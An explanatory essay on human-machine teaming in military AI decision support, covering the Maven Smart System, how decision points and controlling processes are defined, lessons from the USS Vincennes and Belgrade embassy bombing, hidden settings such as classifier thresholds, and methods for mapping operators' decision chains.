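# Human-machine teaming in military decision support: decision points, the choice of steps for AI, authority and training

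## Military decision support and the people who use it

Military decision support is the work of giving information, assessments and options to people in armed forces who make decisions. Staff officers did it with paper maps and grease pencils long before computers. Over the past decade, the US military and several others have moved a growing share of it to AI software. This software can label vehicles in drone video, rank the aircraft able to reach a target and draft the order to send one, but a person is still supposed to make the decisions.

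Military decision support is used in command and control, the military's name for the way a commander directs forces. Command is the authority to give orders, and control is the work of finding out what happened to them and making corrections, using reports, radios and staff procedures. Nobody commanding more than a handful of people does this alone, so headquarters divide the work among staff.

This section is about operators, meaning anyone who uses a system to do a military job. They include battle managers, who match aircraft to tasks during a fight; targeting analysts, who work out what objects in images are; logistics planners; and commanders who read the screen themselves. Much of their work is collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in an interview that 97 percent of the time used to go to collecting data and 3 percent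 to analysing it. The interview is quoted in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. His figures are a recollection, not the result of a time study, but they explain why the software found willing users.

The usual shorthand for an operator's thinking is the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which comes from US Air Force colonel John Boyd. For example, a supply officer reads that an artillery battery has fired most of its shells (observe). She checks this against tomorrow's fire plan and sees that the battery will run out by noon (orient). She picks a depot to draw on (decide) and sends trucks (act), which changes what there is to observe next. Boyd cared about tempo because the side that completes the loop sooner acts on a picture that is still roughly accurate, while the other side reacts to an outdated one.

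The loop describes one pilot well. A headquarters is more complicated, because dozens of people are each partway through their own loop, and one person's action is what the next person observes. The four steps also leave out who may decide, by when and from what information, which is most of what a software designer needs to know.

### What an AI decision support system does

An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to gather information, produce assessments or options and help carry out decisions that people make. In *Beyond Targeting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) acknowledge that the literature has no single clean definition. They then offer their own, listing six functions and describing an AI-DSS as performing all of them.

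| Function | What the software does | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in many kinds of data, links them and keeps the result current | Weather reports, unit positions and ammunition returns go into one store |
| Generate | Produces assessments and options for a particular user's job | A logistics planner gets a list of the units most likely to run short of shells, with ways to resupply them |
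| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer sets up a screen that shows only her own tasks |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow from a decision | The software drafts the situation update that has to go up the chain |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture, filtered by what each may see | An allied headquarters receives a report without the restricted details |
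| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Target details pass into the Army's artillery control software with no retyping |

Only the second row matches what most people picture when they hear "AI". Ingesting, sharing and interfacing mostly involve moving data between systems and people. But in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's two case studies, getting data out of individual units' spreadsheets and slides looked like a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Their rule that an AI-DSS must perform all six functions is also fairly strict. A program that only labels tanks in photographs would count only as a component of an AI-DSS.

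In Boyd's cycle, ingesting corresponds to observation, generating to orientation and automating to action. No function in the list is called "decide", and this separates an AI-DSS from an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An AI-DSS waits for a person to decide, even though some of these systems can transmit a strike order once that person approves it. Palantir, which builds the best-known American system, says its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to the Reuters text in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). A vendor can vouch for a system's design, but whether the people who approved targets from such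 systems in Gaza and Iran were still deciding anything depends on how they behaved.

AI-DSS use newer AI than older computer aids do, but they are not necessarily more autonomous. In the 1980s the US military fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which contained expert systems, programs that apply rules people wrote in advance. Operators could set these systems to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. A forty-year-old rule-based program can therefore be more autonomous than a modern AI-DSS.

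Operators can check a rule-based system by looking up its written rules, but a newer AI model that has learned patterns from example images has no such rules to look up. Its accuracy depends on how closely current images resemble those examples. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), an earlier CSET study, describes how soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, then worked with its developers to improve it. They noticed the problem because they knew what good output looked like. The software itself may not warn operators, since an image classifier can report a wrong label with high confidence, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out.

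### The spread of the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label drone imagery by machine. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. The resulting platform is the Maven Smart System. In the targeting workflow that CSIS describes from public demonstrations, a computer-vision model puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The operator selects the target, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same system. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

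The claim that has done most to promote AI decision support is that 20 people now do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. It goes back to Probasco's 2024 study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She compared the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people with the 2003 Iraq war's cell for time-critical targets, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members", and wrote that the corps had matched its performance. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

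I̶t is worth holding the ratio loosely.

The 20-person cell worked in an exercise that ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, while the Iraq cell worked in a war. The passage gives no figures for targets, times or errors for either cell. The two headcounts may also measure different things, since 20 is the number of people in the cell and 2,000 is the number the Iraq cell benefited from. The 20 don't include engineers from the at least 21 software and AI companies that helped build Maven. Satellites and networks also improved a good deal over those two decades, regardless of AI.

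The claim has become firmer as it has been repeated. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 warfighters in 2022 "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel", without mentioning that this happened in an exercise. CSIS quotes the 2024 passage but dates the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. All three accounts report the same finding. A large reduction in personnel is plausible, since the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, describes people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems before Maven, but the published evidence is too weak to establish a hundredfold reduction.

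The growth in users is better documented. The platform had about 20,000 in May 2025. A senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir claims that the user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. The official figures fit that pace up to January but suggest a doubling time closer to eight months since then. What counts as a user is less clear. Palantir's technology chief told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, which is hard to reconcile with 20,000 a year later if the number was doubling every six months.

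Monthly activity is a more telling measure, and about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August 2026 training summit, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The service has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. From 1 October, it extended accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Most of these users will never select a target. Stanley says the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, and he also wants to use it for supply chains, readiness and budgeting (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

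Maven's official status is less clear. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that it become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. He also moved its oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office. In late November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still described a directive to make the change and did not report that it had been completed. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who was running the programme, which by then had over 100,000 users and a contract ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion.

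### Whether a machine can be on the team

Armed forces often call this pairing of operators and software human-machine teaming, because the two share a task and depend on each other's output. This mutual dependence distinguishes it from ordinary tool use. For example, when an analyst corrects the labels on a detection, the correction changes what the next person's software will rank, and that ranking changes what the analyst looks at next.

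Researchers have argued about the word "team" for two decades. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people need in order to work together: they must agree to pursue a common goal, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. The paper presents these as challenges because the automation of the day met them poorly. On this view, "team player" is a design standard. A program that silently reorders its recommendations when a data feed drops out fails that standard in a way an engineer can address.

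Groom and Nass (2007), in *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, doubted that machines could be teammates at all, since they lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self on which human teams rely. Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered AI*, objected more to the teammate metaphor's effect on designers, who may try to imitate a colleague when they could build a powerful tool that a person controls. He also argued that the metaphor blurs who is responsible. This matters more in a military setting than elsewhere, because a court martial can hold a lieutenant, but not software, responsible for passing on a bad target.

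Both sides want operators who can predict and overrule the software, so their disagreement matters less for most design purposes than it may seem, but it does affect what operators expect. People assume that a competent colleague will speak up when unsure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that tools to detect AI failures automatically, or to warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong, generally do not exist yet. An operator who takes "teammate" literally will therefore wait for a warning that may not come. "Teaming" is a safe enough name for the shared task, provided nobody takes it to mean that the software can notice its own mistakes or be held responsible for them.

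### Why the steps come first

When people share a task, a change to one part of it also affects the people doing the other parts. For example, Maven lets Army artillery units find and assign targets faster, so they can fire faster and run out of ammunition sooner. This moved the bottleneck to resupply planners, who had no help from the new software. They still coordinate by voice, email and chat, using unit reports with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose ammunition as a case study for this reason.

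Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss, according to Probasco. If 20 people in a targeting cell split these decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one. Software that finds possible targets faster does not shorten the time a person needs to judge each one, and it may leave less time to do so. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that a faster process rarely brings much operational improvement unless decision roles, validation duties and oversight also change.

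Targeting, logistics and air planning are each a chain of separate decisions, taken by different people under different rules, so whether AI should help with any of them as a whole is too coarse a question. Supporting one decision changes the workload, the timing and sometimes the purpose of those next to it. The US Air Force has mapped its command decisions in this way and used the map to design experiments. Choosing where AI belongs in a chain starts with knowing what the steps are, who takes each one and what has to happen first.

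## What a decision point is and what controls it

In US military planning, a decision point is a step at which somebody has to choose. Engineers apply the idea to something smaller, and this difference affects which steps are listed as candidates for AI support.

### Two meanings of the term

The U.S. Army's *FM 1-02.1 Operational Terms* defines a decision point as "a point in space and time" at which the commander or staff "anticipates making a key decision" about a specific course of action. The definition comes from joint planning doctrine.

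Suppose a brigade commander holds a tank battalion in reserve while an enemy column approaches a fork in the road. One branch leads to a town she must hold and the other to her supply depot. The column needs two hours to get from the fork to either place, and her reserve can reach either in ninety minutes. She therefore has thirty minutes after the column passes the fork to send the battalion the right way, or the column will get there first. Her staff can work this out a day ahead, mark the decision point on the map and assign a drone to watch the fork.

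Staffs record such points in two documents. One is the decision support template, a map overlay that shows where the decision points lie and how long forces take to move between places. The Company Leader's *Commander's Decisions* (2020) quotes an official description that calls it a "combined intelligence and operations graphic". The other is the decision support matrix, a table of the decision points and the actions that go with each. Marine Corps University teaches that the matrix also links each point to the areas to watch, the sensors that will cover them and the possible responses. In a podcast on DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, Major Robert Rose recommends rehearsing these responses so that subordinate units know their part before the plan changes.

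For engineers, a decision point is a choice that isn't tied to a particular place or time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes an Air Force model that splits command and control into separate choices, each with the information a person needs to make it. One of them is which available weapon best suits a given target, a choice a battle manager may make dozens of times in a shift.

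The planner's list is much shorter than the engineer's. The Company Leader offers five common decisions as a starting point for a matrix, while Army leaders want 1,000 decisions an hour from Maven. The planner's list also contains only decisions that somebody foresaw. According to From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022), staffs usually wargame to confirm the plan they have already chosen and avoid situations in which it would fail. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but if it is right, the list leaves out the decision points a commander would need most.

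The engineer's list has a different gap. It covers a choice and the information it requires, but not who may make the choice or how long they have. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* groups timelines, decision points and authorities as things joint planners should integrate across commands. A useful definition for AI support keeps the engineer's small unit and adds the planner's time limit. It defines a decision point as a place in the chain where a named person or system must settle one question, with stated inputs, options and a deadline.

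Both meanings differ from that of "decisive point", which is a place, event or function that gives a commander a marked advantage. The terms are similar enough that an exchange in Small Wars Journal (2013) was about whether Army manuals disagreed or had simply mixed them up. If a bridge is the decisive point, for example, the decision point might be a junction twenty kilometres before it, where the commander must commit to taking the bridge.

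### The parts of a decision point

The supply officer with the artillery battery that will run out of shells by noon has a decision point with eight parts.

| Part | What it specifies | In the ammunition example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What makes the decision necessary now | The battery reports that it has fired most of its shells |
| Question | The one thing to settle | Which depot should resupply the battery? |
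| Inputs | The information the decider needs | Stock at each depot, the state of the roads, tomorrow's fire plan |
| Options | The choices actually open | The north depot, the south depot, or slower firing |
| Decider | The person or system that settles it | The brigade supply officer |
| Deadline | The last moment at which the answer is still useful | 06:00, since loading takes two hours and the drive takes four |
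| Reversibility | How long somebody can undo the choice, and at what cost | The trucks can turn back cheaply until they cross the river |
| Output | What the next person or system receives | A movement order for the truck company |

The question has to be a single one. "Can we strike that truck?" fails because it combines four questions: whether the truck is a missile launcher, whether civilians are nearby, whether the rules permit a strike, and which weapon to use. A targeting analyst can answer the first but may not know the rules. Software that is good at recognising launchers would also get credit for answering the other three.

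Deadline and reversibility are easy to leave blank, but together they show how much checking of a decision is possible and warranted. If the supply officer picks the wrong depot at 05:00, she can recall the trucks, but a missile in flight can't be called back. Two decisions may need the same inputs and take equally long, yet deserve very different amounts of scrutiny because only one can be undone.

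A task, unlike a decision point, has no open question. Counting shells is a task, even when it takes skill and an hour of work. It becomes a decision point when two reports conflict and the clerk has to choose which to believe. If the procedure still classifies this as counting, nobody will review the clerk's choice.

A phase is a stretch of an operation, and it usually contains many decision points. Under U.S. Army guidance, planners describe an operation by phase, along with its decision points and the criteria for moving from one phase to the next. For example, phase two might start when a bridge is secure, but someone must still decide whether the bridge counts as secure with one sniper left on the far bank.

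An approval gate is a rule that work cannot continue until a particular person agrees. The Army's planning process has one near its end. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022) summarises the process in seven steps: the staff (1) receives a mission, (2) analyses it, (3) develops courses of action, (4) wargames them, (5) compares them, (6) obtains approval for one and (7) writes the order. By the time the commander approves a course of action in step six, the staff has already ruled out others by not developing them in step three. The gate is a decision point only if the commander has the relevant information, a real alternative to approving and time to consider it.

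### Controlling processes and the control loop

The table describes the supply officer's decision but doesn't explain why it takes that form. One rule determines how low stocks must fall before the battery reports, and another determines which depots she may draw on. These rules are examples of controlling processes, which are the procedures, rules, information flows and approvals that determine when a decision point arises, which options people may choose and how they check the result.

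"Controlling process" is not a standard term. The Army's dictionary defines "control" and "control measure", a means of regulating forces, but has no entry for it. The dictionary does define many things that would qualify as controlling processes. The controlled supply rate is the rate of ammunition use that supplies can support, and it limits how much a battery may fire even before anyone makes a request to the supply officer. A coordinated fire line is a line on the map beyond which artillery may fire without further coordination. If a headquarters moves that line two kilometres forward, every target in the strip it has crossed now needs a coordination decision that it did not need before.

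The closest established idea comes from systems safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the approach, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and John Thomas, 2018) sets out its working method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The method starts from a loop in which a controller issues a control action to the thing it is trying to control and receives feedback on the result. The controller uses this feedback to update its model of the situation, then chooses the next action from that model.

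When a battle manager sends two fighters to intercept an aircraft, for example, she is the controller and her order is the control action. Radar tracks and radio calls are the feedback. Her model is what she believes about where the fighters are, how much fuel they have and who is hostile. She can act only on this model, so if the fighters have less fuel than she thinks, a sensible order may strand them. Her commander runs another control loop above hers, sending down rules and orders and receiving reports.

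(Leveson and Thomas call the thing under control the "controlled process". Here that means the fighters and the air battle. The controlling processes are the rules and channels that shape the loop around them.)

An AI decision support system usually works on the feedback side of this loop, where it labels objects and summarises reports, though it may also draft the control action. The operator receives a wrong label as information about the world, so it can change her model before she has knowingly decided anything.

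Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | A military example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when the situation requires it | An air defence officer gives no hold-fire order as friendly aircraft return through his sector |
| The controller gives it when it causes harm | A ship's captain orders missiles fired at an airliner |
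| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Artillery gets the order to cease fire after its own infantry has entered the target area |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | A jamming aircraft switches off before the last bomber has left the range of enemy radar |

A safe order can become unsafe within minutes, so the analyst has to record the conditions as well as the action. The analyst then asks why a competent person would give the order when it is unsafe. The feedback may have been wrong or missing, or it may have been correct and the controller still misunderstood the situation. These causes need different remedies, and a tool that helps with one may not help with the other.

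The method does not calculate probabilities, so it can show that a failure is possible but not how often to expect it. Its results also depend on the analysts thinking of the right conditions. It is best used here to find questions about a decision, and the two cases below show the kind of answers that result.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military jets. Seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at the aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. The official US inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, produced the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

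The decision was Rogers's, and the trigger was an unidentified aircraft heading towards his ship. He could fire, keep sending warnings or wait. His deadline depended on how close he could safely let an attacker come. He first intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about half that distance away. Once he fired, he could not reverse the choice.

Fogarty's team compared the crew's accounts with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But people in the ship's combat information centre had reported an F-14 fighter that was descending and picking up speed. The investigators traced the F-14 identification to an operator who had left his interrogation equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew away. The equipment probably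 picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The investigators blamed the reports of a descent on stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people fitted new data to the story they already believed.

In control-loop terms, the ship had correct feedback on altitude, but its crew had a wrong model. Rogers then gave an order that would have been reasonable if the model had been right, and the result was disastrous.

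The Vincennes's warnings made things worse because the crew took the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility. The ship sent seven warnings on a military distress frequency, which the airliner could not receive, and three on the civilian one. Silence on the military channel was no evidence of an attack, because an airliner was certain not to answer there and an attacking fighter was only likely not to. An input is useful only if it would look different if the answer were different.

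Although this was an American inquiry into an American ship, its finding on the altitude can largely be trusted because it rests on recordings and contradicts the crew's testimony. The inquiry's conclusion that Aegis worked as designed is less reassuring, because the design was part of the problem. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display and call it out. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended further work on the displays when he endorsed the report.

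Later analysts, including Luke Swartz in *Overwhelmed by Technology* (2001), have also proposed a mix-up over track numbers, the labels Aegis gives each aircraft. On this account, the airliner's number changed partway through, and its old number passed to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong plane. If so, the rule for assigning track numbers was a controlling process that contributed to 290 deaths, and "the crew misread the data" is true but leaves out much of the explanation.

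To support this decision, a tool would have needed to show the captain the altitude trend. A tool that ranked weapons or sped up the firing sequence would not have saved anyone, even if it had worked perfectly.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave a congressional committee the official explanation that July in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

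The CIA had the target agency's street address but needed coordinates for the bombing. None of the three maps it consulted showed the building, so an intelligence officer estimated its position with methods that the military teaches for land navigation. These methods give only an approximate location, and the position he arrived at was the embassy's.

The CIA then reviewed the proposed target at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file went forward with no warning that the location was an estimate, and reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate.

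Checking the coordinates against a database only confirmed that the target sheet matched the figures an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered there. Tenet called this process circular. A separate check for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites nearby found none, because every database still had the Chinese embassy at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building several times, but no one had asked them.

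The number of checks can be misleading when they all rely on the same source. If three independent reviewers each miss one error in ten, all three together will miss about one in a thousand, but if they all consult the same wrong entry, they will miss the error every time. An AI decision support system that links dozens of sources could repeat this fault on a larger scale by showing an operator five records that agree because four were copied from the fifth.

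An intelligence officer who had come across the target by chance doubted the marked location, because he remembered that the supply agency was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that tended to support him, but he was unable to pass it on before leaving for a training course. When he returned on 7 May he learned that the building was on that night's list, rang Naples again and heard that the aircraft was on its way. The people he spoke to thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters. The strike could still have been called off at that point, but there was no procedure for delaying it when someone raised a doubt.

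The final decision to bomb had every part that a decision point should have, including inputs that several offices had apparently verified. The mistake came earlier, when the CIA treated finding the building as a task rather than a decision. Someone had to decide, on weak evidence, which of several buildings matched an address, and that decision needed its own reviewer.

All this assumes that the official account is true, which Beijing did not accept. According to the encyclopedia article *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*, an investigation published in October 1999 by The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken cited anonymous sources and concluded that the bombing was deliberate. If they were right, the story of failed checks is a cover, and we can learn nothing about databases from it. Tenet was not a neutral witness. Still, his account admits a series of specific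 and embarrassing failures, and his concern about databases predates the bombing. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that Tenet had issued a secret document in March 1999 that named the state of intelligence databases as one of his top concerns.

Nearly all the repairs were to controlling processes. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), testifying as deputy defence secretary, pledged to change the targeting procedures. Tenet promised faster updates to critical databases and said that government agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened. These changes gave the person who approves a strike a better chance of receiving the correct address, without improving how that person reasons.

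### Decisions hidden in settings

Tenet mentioned in passing that the databases were "constructed to catalog targets not non-targets". Somebody had chosen that purpose, and it determined what staff would keep up to date. By 1999 the choice looked like a fixed property of the equipment. AI software contains many choices of this kind, and a commander would recognise some of them as decisions.

The confidence threshold is the clearest example. An image classifier scores each object, say from 0 to 1, on how strongly it resembles a missile launcher, and the software shows the operator only the objects that score above a set value. Suppose an area has 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. The figures below are invented to illustrate a real trade-off.

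| | Threshold of 0.8 | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers shown to the operator | 40 | 47 |
| Other vehicles shown by mistake | 19 | 95 |
| Launchers never shown | 10 | 3 |
| Time to check everything shown, at 72 seconds each | 71 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes |

An engineer who set the classifier's threshold at 0.8 last spring decided that saving the operator about an hour and forty minutes was worth missing ten launchers. That may well be the right choice, but it is a judgement about military risk, and the operator cannot revisit it because a launcher that never appears on the screen triggers no decision point. The trade-off can also change over time. If the classifier gets worse as the weather changes, as soldiers found with an earlier algorithm, a threshold of 0.8 will hide a different number of launchers in January than in June.

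Ranking rules control decisions less visibly. Suppose the software lists aircraft by how soon they can reach a target. The first would arrive in six minutes with a large bomb, and the fourth in eleven minutes with a small one that would spare the house next door. An operator in a hurry picks the first, but whoever wrote the sorting rule had already prioritized speed over avoiding damage to the house. If the screen shows only the top three aircraft, the operator can't choose the fourth.

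Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's model, told DefenseScoop that he wants services working "behind the glass", mostly out of the operator's sight, to provide rich options that counterbalance human biases. There is a good case for this, since nobody could do the job while inspecting every calculation, and people do get stuck on their first idea, as the Vincennes crew did. But correcting a bias means deciding what an unbiased list of options would look like, and that decision is also mostly hidden from the operator.

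In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) distinguish the developers who build an AI system and the users who consult it from the integrators who fit it into an existing organisation. They argue that people blame failures on "design faults" or "user error" and forget the integrators. Their article is about decisions to go to war and relies on concepts and historical examples rather than measurements, but its point about integrators also applies to choices such as where to set a threshold. A developer may not know that an operator has 72 seconds for each target, and the operator may not know that a threshold exists, so someone has to bring those two facts together before the value is fixed.

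Müller and colleagues give an example from 1942 that does not involve AI. Japanese forces kept using the same codeword, AF, for one location. To learn what it meant, the Americans broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues attribute the weakness to how people used the code. The radio operator who sent the report was following a convention that someone else had set long before.

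A setting of this kind fits both definitions. It was a decision point for the engineer, who had a question, some test data and a release date, and it is a controlling process for the operator because it determines which decisions reach her and with what options. An obvious objection is that every design choice affects the operator somehow, even the type size, so a list of hidden decisions could be endless.

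A team can test whether a setting affects decisions by replaying a day's data with the setting changed. If the change puts different targets on the screen or a different option at the top, the setting belongs on the map of the decision chain, with a named owner, the reason for its current value and a review date. Who may change it during an operation is a question of authority. If the targets and the top option stay the same on several varied days, including some with bad weather and missing data, the team can reasonably leave the setting to the engineers.

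## How to map an operator's chain of decisions

A map of a decision chain shows the decision points in a piece of work, the controlling processes that shape each one and the information that passes between them. Analysts build these maps by reading manuals, interviewing people and watching them work. They use hierarchical task analysis to identify the official steps and the critical decision method to learn what experienced people notice. The decision ladder shows what someone has to know before acting, and interdependence analysis shows who could do each step and who could help.

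Ammunition resupply is a good example to try them on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco draw on the US Army's field manual for artillery to divide the process into four steps:

1. Forecast how much ammunition the artillery units will need, based on the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy situation.
2. Collect figures on what each unit has and what it has fired. Units send these in a logistics status report, or LOGSTAT, with their expected needs for the next 24 to 72 hours.
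3. Check the figures, find out what is available along the supply chain and write the order.
4. Plan and carry out the delivery. This involves the supply point, the transport staff, the receiving unit and any commander whose area the trucks will cross.

Each of these steps contains several questions for different people, so none is a decision point yet. Even step 3, which sounds like paperwork, can require someone to choose which battery gets fewer shells than it needs, for example when the depots hold 900 and the batteries need 1,200.

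The analyst also has to decide where the chain ends. If the map stops when the order goes out, it leaves out the battery's confirmation of delivery, which tells the supply officer whether the convoy arrived.

### Breaking the work into tasks

Hierarchical task analysis starts with a goal and asks what people must do to reach it, then asks the same about each answer. John Annett and Keith Duncan developed it in Britain in the 1960s to design industrial training. The analyst also writes a "plan" for each group of tasks, which gives their order and any conditions. Step 3 might come out like this:

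- 3.1 Check the batteries' stock figures.
- 3.2 Compare them with the forecast.
- 3.3 Find out what the depots can supply.
- 3.4 If there is not enough for everyone, divide it up.
- 3.5 Write the order and get approval.

The "if" in 3.4 probably marks a decision point, because someone has to judge whether there is enough. "Check" in 3.1 may involve another. Searching the breakdown for conditions and for verbs such as "check" and "assess" quickly gives a first list of decision points.

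In principle, an analyst could keep dividing tasks forever. One common rule is to multiply the probability of a mistake by the severity of its consequences, and stop when the result is small enough to accept. By this rule, the analyst would break down the choice of shell further, because a battery with 105 mm guns can't fire 155 mm shells, but would leave writing the date on the order as a single step.

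Few methods cover more of the work than this one, and analysts can use its list as a common starting point for the other methods. But an analyst who relies on manuals will map the work as the Army intended it, and even experts may leave out steps they do without thinking.

### Interviewing experts about real incidents

An interviewer using the critical decision method looks for this missing knowledge by taking an expert through one difficult event several times. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the method in studies of firefighters. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain that expertise is easiest to see in events that are difficult but not entirely new. Experts do routine work so automatically that they struggle to describe it, and on an entirely new kind of problem they are novices like anyone else.

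The interview has five stages:

1. The expert and the interviewer choose a recent incident in which someone less experienced might have failed.
2. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions.
3. Together they build a timeline, and the expert often draws a map.
4. The interviewer goes through the timeline and asks which cues changed the expert's understanding of the situation.
5. The interviewer goes through it again and asks about each decision point. What else could the expert have done? What information was missing? Where would a novice have gone wrong?

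Suppose a supply officer recalls a night when a battery reported 400 shells. It was firing 60 an hour, so it seemed to have enough for 6 hours 40 minutes, and delivery took six hours. But the count was six hours old, and the battery had only 40 shells left. If she had trusted the report, the battery would have been without shells for more than five hours. She became suspicious and rang the battery because the figure was the same as in the previous report, although she had heard the battery's fire missions on the radio all night.

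The task analysis recorded all this as "check the batteries' stock figures". The interview identifies a decision point, where she chooses between acting on the report and asking for a new count. It also identifies a cue that software could look for, which is an unchanged figure from a battery that has been firing.

According to Klein and MacGregor, interviews with paramedics using this method produced a list of cues for recognising heart attack victims, even before the standard symptoms appeared. The list became the basis for a training video.

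The main weakness is that the interviewer depends on the expert's memory. Klein and MacGregor usually ask about incidents from the previous three months. Their impression from interviews, which they did not compare with records, is that people seem to remember critical incidents well even after a year. Experts are also more likely to pick a vivid incident than a dull one, though a small stock error that happens every week may matter more than a well-known shortage. Finding the right expert is also a problem, because rank is an unreliable guide to skill and the best people are often too busy for a long interview.

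AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, has published a guide to the older method that Klein adapted. *Critical Incident Technique* recommends interviewing the main decision-maker in an incident, but notes that the technique also works with groups, which suits resupply better. An analyst could interview the supply officer, the sergeant who counts the shells and the convoy commander about the same night, then compare their timelines. If the sergeant remembers sending a corrected count at 02:00 and the supply officer never saw it, the analyst has found a broken information flow that neither could have described alone.

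### Rasmussen's decision ladder

While an interview shows how one person handled one night, the decision ladder sets out what anyone would need to work through to make the same decision, even when experience is no help. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, developed it in the 1970s after studying how experienced power station workers talked through their jobs. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) describes it as a template for what has to be done, regardless of who does it or how.

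The diagram looks like a stepladder. Boxes represent activities, such as observing or planning, and ovals represent what a person knows as a result. In the ammunition case, the supply officer starts at the bottom of the left leg when a stock report alerts her to a possible shortage. She gathers the latest counts and the fire plan, and works out that the battery will run out of shells at noon. At the top, she predicts the consequences and weighs the goals of keeping the battery firing today and saving shells for tomorrow's attack. Going down the right leg, she sets a target of 300 shells at the battery by 11:00, chooses the trucks and the depot, plans the movement and sends the order.

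Experts rarely go through every step of the decision ladder. One shortcut is a "leap" from one state of knowledge directly to another. *Using the Decision Ladder to Understand Human Decision-Making Processes* gives the example of someone who understands the state of a system and knows from experience what task to perform. A supply officer who learns that the battery will run out at noon may immediately think of sending six trucks from the north depot. Experts can also start partway up the ladder or work backwards. If six trucks are about to return empty, the officer may start with the trucks and look for a battery that could use them.

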